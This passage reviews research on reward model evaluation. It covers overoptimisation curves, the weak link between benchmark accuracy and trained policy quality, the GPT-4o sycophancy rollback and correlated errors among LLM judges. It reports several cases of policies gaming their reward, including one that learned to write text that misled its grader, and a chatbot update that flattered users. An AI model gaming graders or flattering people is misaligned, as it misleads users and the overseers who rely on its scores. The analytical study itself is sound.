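About a tenth of the proxy's gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%. Accuracy would then fully determine the outcome, and the reference reward would never fall as optimisation became stronger.

The ten reward models didn't all follow this pattern. When the reference was the model trained on unaltered labels, the reward it assigned hardly fell as N grew, whichever proxy chose the responses. But when the reference was a model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the reward it assigned eventually fell with nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. The errors must therefore have involved more than independent normal noise.

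### Do flipped labels resemble real differences?

Randomly flipping labels is an unusually mild way to make two reward models differ. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability P, and a researcher flips a share α of the labels. The new labels favour A with probability α + (1 − 2α)P, which, as long as α is below one half, is above 50% exactly when P is. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, flipping would therefore shrink the gaps between responses' scores without changing their order. For example, flipping 20% of the labels would shrink a score lead of 2 under Bradley–Terry to about 1.

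Real training data are limited, so flipped labels do cause ranking errors, but the flips don't favour any particular kind of response. Reward models from different developers can differ systematically, for example in how much they reward length or refusals, and a policy can learn to exploit such a pattern. The ten models also share a base model and a set of prompts, so the experiment leaves out the mismatches that mattered most in the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 are therefore probably higher than a developer comparing public reward models would find.

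Wen and colleagues also tested two other sets of reward models, using only best-of-N. They trained one set from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the other on different amounts of the data. The correlation between accuracy and outcome was much lower for the second set. They suggest this is because those models were very similar, which again makes it hard to choose between them by accuracy. They also had public reward models choose the best of 32 responses to a set of chat questions, and GPT-4o judged the chosen responses. Higher RewardBench accuracy tended to go with better responses, but reward models of similar accuracy gave noticeably different results.

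### Which test responses make a benchmark more predictive?

A developer can improve a test set without inventing a new metric. Wen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and compared several measures of agreement between proxy and reference. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the NDR. The standard deviations come from repeatedly drawing the test responses at random.

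| Measure of agreement | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.05 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs per prompt | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.02 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.02 |
| Reference reward of the proxy's top choice | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.02 |
| NDCG | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.04 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.03 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.01 |

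Extra responses help a little, but the choice of ranking measure hardly matters. Accuracy over all ten pairs and Kendall's tau contain the same information without ties, so the small difference between their rows shows how much of the variation is noise.

Chatterjee's ξ did best by a tiny margin, but it has a serious weakness for this purpose. It sorts the responses by reference reward and adds up how much the proxy's rank changes from each response to the next:

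ξ = 1 − 3 Σ|R_(i+1) − R_i| / (n² − 1).

If five responses are sorted by the reference and a proxy agrees perfectly, the proxy's rank changes by one at each of four steps, so ξ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A proxy that ranks the responses in reverse order also gets 0.5. The measure worked here because all ten reward models had learned from mostly the same labels, so no model's ranking was close to the reverse of another's.

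Calibration error measures whether a reward model's confidence matches how often it is right. It predicted almost nothing about the trained policy. This makes sense because a reward model that gives every response the same score is useless, but it has 50% confidence on every pair and can be perfectly calibrated.

More responses per prompt also cost more to label. When Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of responses, using more responses per prompt and fewer prompts generally predicted outcomes better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When they fixed the number of noisy pairwise comparisons annotators would have to make, extra responses per prompt still improved predictions for best-of-N, but not noticeably for PPO.

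The source of the responses can matter more than their number. RewardBench's pairs gave a correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N, higher than any measure in the table, but only 0.61 for PPO, lower than every measure except calibration error. Drawing the test responses from the policy being optimised didn't clearly help. It gave the highest PPO correlation of the five sources tested (0.65) but the lowest for best-of-N (0.64), and most of these differences are small compared with their standard deviations.

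The position of the responses in the reference ranking had a clearer effect. For PPO, the most predictive pairs had a chosen response near the top of the ranking and a rejected one from the middle. This fits the argument that the result of strong optimisation depends on errors among the best responses. For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs had a chosen response from the middle and a rejected one from lower down. Wen and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N's weaker optimisation. That explanation is not fully convincing, since the highest-scoring of 1,280 sampled responses is usually in the top 0.1% of the proxy's scores.

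How well a benchmark predicts results also depends on its prompts. For best-of-N, accuracy on coding prompts best predicted results on coding prompts, and the same was true for maths. This pattern largely disappeared with PPO. The correlation between maths accuracy and maths results was 0.61 for best-of-N but only 0.15 for PPO, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's responses to others.

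### Removing shortcuts from the test pairs

A reward model can pick the correct response in a test pair for reasons unrelated to correctness. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, using 14 public reward models and 500 competition maths problems, with correctness as the reference. In the maths part of the original RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the wrong ones. The correct solutions averaged 219 tokens because they skip steps, while the wrong ones averaged 407. A reward model could therefore score well by preferring short solutions.

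Kim and colleagues compared 16 test designs by how well each predicted a measure they call the degree of overoptimisation. They had each reward model choose the best of up to 1,024 solutions and fitted two curves to the results, one for the reference reward, f, and one for the proxy score, g. Both are functions of x, the square root of the KL divergence from the policy. Then

γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx,

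taken from zero to the largest divergence tested. A γ near 0 means that the proxy's score rises and falls with actual correctness. Measuring γ directly takes more than 500,000 scored solutions per reward model, so a small test set that predicts it would save a lot of work.

The table gives the squared correlation (r²) between γ and the score on seven of the designs, for one of the two policies tested.

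| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from the GPT-4 version | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten step by step by GPT-4o | One, from the GPT-4 version | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten | One solution in three styles | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten | Three, from different models | 0.92 |
| Three, from different models | Three, from different models; every correct one must win | 0.94 |
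| Three, from different models | Three, from different models; average over all nine pairs | 0.89 |

Rewriting the human solutions and taking wrong ones from many models made the largest difference. Adding more wrong solutions helped only when they made different mistakes, because three versions of one mistake test little more than one version does. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier paper by the same team, also favoured comparing one correct solution with several wrong ones.

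γ correlates strongly with best-of-N performance on the same 500 problems partly because the reference curve used to calculate γ consists of best-of-N results. PPO results are a more independent test, and γ still had an r² above 0.7 with them. But the benchmark design that best predicted γ was not the best predictor of PPO results. The best designs for PPO had an r² above 0.83, while a design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for PPO. Kim and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it, and advise against designing a benchmark solely to predict overoptimisation. With 14 reward models, however, the gap between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance.

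One study found that requiring every correct solution to outscore the wrong ones predicted best-of-N results better, while averaging over all pairs predicted PPO results better. The difference is plausible because best-of-N can select a single overrated wrong solution, while PPO learns from the scores of all the responses it samples.

The approach also worked for code, where a test with three correct and three wrong responses predicted best-of-16 results for nine reward models better than RewardBench did. On safety prompts, the approach's scores had a Spearman correlation above 0.6 with the results, but r² was not statistically significant. Scores on RM-Bench, another public benchmark, had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

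### When the test rewards getting first place right

A developer mainly needs to know which reward model is best, so measures that give more weight to the top of a ranking seem suited to judging a benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* uses several such measures. The benchmark tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two good responses, only one of which meets that user's specific criteria, and the best reward models reach about 76% accuracy.

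The researchers ranked six reward models by their accuracy on this benchmark. They also used each one for best-of-16 and PPO with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and ranked the reward models by the quality of the resulting responses. A larger language model graded those responses against the user's criteria.

| Agreement between the two rankings | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.93 |
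| Rank-biased overlap | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Weighted tau | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.26 | 0.37 |

All these figures are higher than those for two existing personalised test sets, but they give very different impressions of how well the benchmark works. NDCG is high almost entirely because InternLM2-7B came first on the benchmark and in both outcomes. In the version of NDCG used here, the best of six models has a gain of 63, the second 31 and the last 1. If the benchmark ranks the best model first, NDCG can't fall below 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order.

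Spearman's rho is low mainly because of InternLM2-1.8B, which had the lowest benchmark accuracy but produced the second-best results with both methods. Without it, rho would be 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. With only six models, rho must reach about 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance, so neither set of figures establishes much.

The researchers argue that the rankings are robust because they measured each model's accuracy on 767 to 1,074 pairs per domain, with margins of error of about three percentage points. More test pairs make each accuracy more precise, but they can't compensate for having only six reward models. Still, the choice of reward model mattered. PPO with InternLM2-7B raised the average score from about 0.14 to 0.33, while PPO with the larger InternLM2-20B lowered it to 0.08.

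## When did good test results hide what a reward signal would train?

Correlations across many reward models show how often a test score misleads developers. Researchers have to follow individual training runs to see how this happens, because there they can plot the proxy's score and the reference reward side by side.

### The first measured curves

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how the reference reward changes as a policy is optimised further against a proxy. Their reference was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the reference.

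The proxy's score kept rising, while the reference reward typically rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas describe the reference reward R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to a KL divergence of 25, far beyond any practical N. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it predicted later results up to N = 60,000 well.

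Larger proxies had a smaller β, so training against them could go further before the reference reward fell, and that reward reached a higher peak. Policy size made little difference, as the reference reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Results for individual prompts were much noisier than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses. The proxy gave it 0.23 and the reference 0.48. Among 1,000 responses, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the reference gave that answer −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy scored an answer about a pothole highest, and the reference score rose to 0.55.

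Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to overoptimisation, whether a larger model or more training data produced that loss. Held-out loss might therefore have been enough to compare these proxies. But they all came from one model family and were trained the same way.

Later work found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reference and found that the peak reference reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

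### More accurate judges, lower-rated policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared two kinds of LLM judge for creative writing that learned from the same reference judge. To make the reference, they trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 22,000 other pairs.

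Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then learned to predict the reference's labels. One group answered directly with "A" or "B", while the other wrote out its reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on 1,000 test pairs.

Next, the researchers used each judge to train policies through online DPO. The current policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy learns from that choice before writing more. The researchers saved the policy's stories every ten steps and had the reference compare them. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 100-point lead implies winning 64% of the time.

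The table shows the Elo lead of the policy trained by the direct-answer judge over the one trained by the reasoning judge, each at its highest-rated point. The win rates are calculated from these leads.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with direct answers (Elo) | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
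| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The less accurate kind of judge produced the higher peak in seven of eight settings, and in five of those seven the interval for the difference excludes zero. Its policies also lost less between their peak and the end of training, an average of 60 points compared with 130 for policies trained by reasoning judges.

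Higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy, even between versions of the same judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training and trained a policy with each version. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy than the 300-step version.

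One run shows overoptimisation directly. Between steps 320 and 460, a policy's rating from the trained reasoning judge that supplied its reward rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501. Whether the reference rated it above a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, which was only 60% accurate, depends on the stopping step. It trailed by 501 to 542 at step 460 but led by 577 to 414 at step 450, and its peak was much higher.

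### Why a fixed test set missed this

The test pairs were stories by people on Reddit, but during training the judges compared stories by the policy, and those stories changed as the policy learned. A weakness in a judge that affects very few human stories can affect most of the policy's stories later in training.

Suppose the reference ranks stories lower if they end with a moral, and only 20 of 1,000 test pairs compare a story that has a moral with one that doesn't. Judge A always ranks the story with the moral higher, but is right on 85% of the other pairs. Judge B is right on 79% of both kinds of pair.

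| Share of stories that end with a moral | Pairs where only one story has a moral | Judge A's accuracy | Judge B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 2% | 83% | 79% |
| Half of the policy's stories | 50% | 43% | 79% |
| All of the policy's stories | 0% | 85% | 79% |

Judge A has the highest accuracy on the test set, but training with it teaches the policy to add morals to its stories. Halfway through training, Judge A is wrong on more than half of the pairs of the policy's own responses. By the end, its accuracy is higher than ever, because every story has a moral and no pair compares a story that has one with a story that doesn't. So testing a judge on the policy's own responses helps only if it is done at several points during training.

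Some mistakes also change the policy more than others, as in the analysis by Shang and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues give a formula for this in DPO. Let Δ be the difference in log-probability between the better and worse responses under the policy, minus the same difference under the starting policy. Reversing the pair's label changes the gradient of the DPO loss by β∇Δ, which varies in size and direction from pair to pair.

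The judges also affected which pairs the policy learned from. Each judge compared the stories in a pair in both orders, and the training code dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. If a judge's verdicts often cancelled out on a certain kind of story, the code would have dropped many of those stories from the training data.

These explanations are plausible, and they fit the falling correlation between seed variants that Eisenstein and colleagues saw during training. But Raychev and colleagues could not test them, because they had no reliable record of how often each judge agreed with the reference on the policy's own stories.

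### How much depends on the reference judge?

The direct-answer judges learned by imitating the reference's verdicts (supervised fine-tuning), whereas the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. Either the answer format or the training method could explain the result, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies.

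The reference may also have favoured policies trained with the direct-answer judges. It answered directly too, had learned by supervised fine-tuning, and came from the same Qwen3 family as all the smaller judges. On unfamiliar stories, the direct-answer judges might have shared its quirks, so their policies would have earned high ratings by appealing to them. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest comparing the reference with its untrained parent model on stories from early and late in training.

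Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, served as a second judge and compared the peak outputs in two of the settings. It preferred the direct-answer policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42 to 63%. The count was 17 of 40 in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges. The Elo leads in the table imply win rates of 69% and 82% for these settings, so the second judge's preference was uncertain and apparently weaker than the reference's.

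High ratings didn't guarantee varied writing either. When both the policy and the judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the direct-answer policy's peak outputs opened with the same line. A reader of one story might not mind, and a judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others begin the same way.

The intervals in the table cover only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Each condition had one training run, and four of the eight settings used the same pair of 4-billion-parameter judges, so one unusually poor judge could have affected half the results. All the trained judges worked on creative writing, where no one can check an answer for correctness.

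In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) got the opposite result about reasoning. Their reference was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers. They had smaller judges grade single responses from 0 to 9, then used those judges to train policies with GRPO. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference as Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that suits numerical grades, multiplied by 100.

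| Judge | Size | Agreement with reference | Reference's rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Direct answers, with the reference's rubrics | 14B | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 4B | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 8B | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, first trained on the reference's reasoning | 4B | 85.9 | Reached high levels |
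| Reasoning, first trained on the reference's reasoning | 8B | 89.3 | Reached high levels |

Higher agreement did not reliably lead to better policies. The judge with the highest agreement led to overoptimisation, while one with almost the lowest produced highly rated policies. Among the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, some whose agreement differed by 0.8 points had opposite training outcomes.

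Liu and colleagues then read the responses and found that the most successful policy had learned to write text that misled the reference into giving high grades, instead of learning to give better answers. The same kind of text also earned high scores on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A rising reference reward therefore did not prove that the policy had improved, and checking with a second LLM judge would not have revealed the problem.

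The two studies disagree about reasoning, but in both, the judges that trained the highest-rated policies had learned to reach verdicts in the same way as the reference, and reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning did worse. Neither study tested why, but a judge that imitates the reference closely may also pick up its blind spots, so a policy that exploits the judge also exploits the reference.

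### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the weight of each affects how the model behaves. It describes an update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

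A small change in weights can reverse the preference on some prompts without changing it on the rest. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If 2% of test pairs involve such a choice and the signals agree on all the others, the 20% and 30% mixtures agree on 98% of pairs. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't disclose the real weights.

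OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company built many candidate versions and narrowed them down by their scores on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B tests, users preferred the responses of the version OpenAI later released and were more likely to return to it daily.

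The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both depended largely on what users liked. If people enjoy flattery, they reward it during training and again in the A/B tests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test among its release checks and decided to trust the users' response.

Comparing the update with its predecessor might also have understated the problem. The company went back to a version from March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called that version too sycophantic as well.

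This case involved a change in a mixture of rewards, not a measured comparison of two reward models. OpenAI published no figure for how often the old and new mixtures agreed, described no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, and called its explanation an early assessment. The case still shows that a developer can have good offline results and satisfied trial users, and release a model with a serious fault that neither test measured.

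OpenAI did measure a reward's hidden bias in a later, less harmful case, described in its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the company eventually traced the increase to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Its researchers compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to outputs containing either word.

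The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins roughly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had applied the reward only when training that personality. Yet as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased in responses with the personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. Testing the reward only on the prompts it was meant for would have missed that spread.

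## Does agreement among LLM judges show that they share human preferences?

Two LLM judges may agree because both pick the response that people prefer or because both make the same mistake. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they share human preferences if they often make the same mistakes.

Suppose two judges are each 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 0.64/0.68 = 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree, and the second judge adds no information.

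Most pairs of judges fall in between. A tester can measure where by marking each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then calculating the Pearson correlation, ρ, between the two judges' marks. If each judge is right 80% of the time, both are right on 0.64 + 0.16ρ of response pairs and both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Error correlation | How often the judges agree | How often a shared verdict is right |
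|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 84% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

The more the judges' errors coincide, the more often they agree, but each agreement is weaker evidence that their choice is correct. A shared stylistic bias alone can produce the last row. For example, if the better response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, two judges that always pick the longer response are each 80% accurate and make identical errors.

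### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Survey statisticians use a formula for this problem. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate is as noisy as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4 no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLM judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

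By the same formula, ten human labels per item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels. But Kohli drew those ten at random from each item's pool of 100, which removes the effect of any one person's habits across items. If the same ten people labeled every item, their labels might be less independent.

Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on pairs from RewardBench 2. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Two of them were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges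 would be. These figures imply that when one of the three was wrong, another was wrong on the same pair about 60% of the time.

A panel whose errors are more independent isn't necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weak ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges above. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. That panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet it outperformed every member.

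Correlated errors also make results look more certain than they are. Ten judges give 1,000 votes on 100 pairs. When Hossain and colleagues counted these votes as separate observations, the judges' preference for the correct responses was statistically significant in 79% of resampled test sets. Treating each pair as one observation lowered this share to 52%.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

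Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models share more errors on multiple-choice questions when they are built by the same company or from the same base model. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, but independent models would probably exceed that because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

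Using judges from different companies makes their errors only somewhat more independent. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

Some of the errors that judges share follow a pattern. Of the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half were cases where the judges reported a contradiction and the human majority did not. On a separate test with pairs of responses, all nine tended to favour the response shown first. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

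Nobody has isolated the causes of correlated errors among LLM judges, but the likely ones are overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of similar fine-tuning by training three small models as judges with the same reinforcement learning method. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, but the training lasted only 100 steps, and longer training might have a different effect.

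### Judges favour models that make the same mistakes

Shared errors matter for training as well as for panels, because a judge can't penalise a mistake that it also makes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured shared errors with CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA extends the kappa on errors used earlier to questions with several wrong answers. It uses the same formula as kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

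Observed agreement is how often two models would choose the same option if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with k options, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1), where a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on the correct option, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one.

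Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, with both right on 50% and both wrong on 30%. Chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41. If they choose the same wrong option on 20% of all questions, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.49. If they always choose different wrong options, observed agreement is 0.50 and CAPA is 0.15. Kappa on errors is 0.58 in both cases because it does not depend on which wrong answer each model gave.

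Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, as measured by CAPA. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B was ten percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

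Kim and colleagues found a similar bias, which arises because a judge marks another model's wrong answer as correct when the judge would give the same answer itself. Excluding the policy's own model from judging therefore avoids only part of the problem. Both studies used questions with correct answers, so they show the effect of shared errors rather than shared preferences.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that models from different developers were more similar to each other in the more accurate groups. Those models are now old, but Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. When judging the same pairs, strong judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight judges.

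Wrong labels could produce some of this rise. When a label is wrong, every judge that picks the better response is marked wrong, so accurate judges tend to be marked wrong on the same pairs. Suppose 4% of labels are wrong and two judges err independently on 4% of pairs. Each judge appears 92% accurate, and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46. The same share of wrong labels would add only about 0.02 to the correlation between two judges that appear 66% accurate.

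Wrong labels explain the judges' shared errors less well on a set of 300 pairs about safety, where GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 71% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels alone could produce those figures only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong. It seems more likely that the three judges share a view of safety that often differs from the annotators'.

### Comparing judges with people

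Testing whether LLM judges share a view that people don't requires measuring agreement among judges, among people, and between judges and people on the same responses. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measurements for 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Five LLM judges and three people graded each answer on three rubrics. The most objective rubric was task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify.

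If judges and people had the same underlying preferences and differed only through independent noise, the judge–judge and human–human correlations would determine the judge–human correlation. If each judge's grades have a correlation of a with those preferences, and each person's grades a correlation of b, then two judges have a correlation of a² with each other, two people b², and a judge and a person ab. The expected judge–human correlation is therefore the square root of the product of the other two.

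| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person: expected | Judge and person: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On the last two rubrics, the judges agreed with one another about as much as the people did, but much of what the judges agreed on differed from what the people agreed on. On task quality, the actual figure is much closer to the expected one.

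Mukherjee and colleagues express these comparisons as angles. They subtract each rater's average grade from that rater's grades and treat the results as a vector with one coordinate for each response. The angle between two raters' vectors is only another way to express the Pearson correlation, which equals the angle's cosine. The angle is 0° for perfectly correlated grades, 60° for a correlation of 0.5 and 90° for uncorrelated grades.

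The choice of human reference can reverse the result. On task quality, the average judge had a correlation of 0.52 with the mean grade of all three people, which is higher than the 0.47 between two people. It would be wrong to conclude that the judges were closer to people than people were to one another. Averaging cancels some of the raters' individual noise, so the judges had an easier target. If two people have a correlation of h, replacing one person with the average of k people multiplies a judge's correlation by

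√(k / (1 + (k − 1)h)).

With k = 3 and h = 0.47, the factor is 1.24, which accounts for the whole increase from 0.42 to 0.52.

To correct for this, Mukherjee and colleagues set one person aside and compared that person and each judge with the average of the other two people. On task quality, the judges were 4.3° further from that average than the person was. The gap was 11.0° on linguistic acceptability and 9.3° on hallucinations.

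Combining judges reduced these gaps. On task quality, the average of two judges was closer to the reference than one person was. On the other two rubrics, even the average of all five was 3.2° and 1.7° further away than one person. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would remain further away than one person on these rubrics. On hallucinations, however, the extrapolated gap is only 0.8°, which is too small to establish from five judges.

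The comparison between objective and subjective rubrics also includes only one objective rubric. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as subjective, although whether an answer contains invented facts is partly a factual question. The judges may have lacked the knowledge to check.

### A small study of court cases

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three law students and three LLM judges then graded the analyses from 1 to 5. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

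| Criterion | Three judges | Three students |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Conciseness | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The judges agreed with one another far more than the students did on comprehensiveness, but not on conciseness. The judges' grades for comprehensiveness correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but are not a valid substitute for people.

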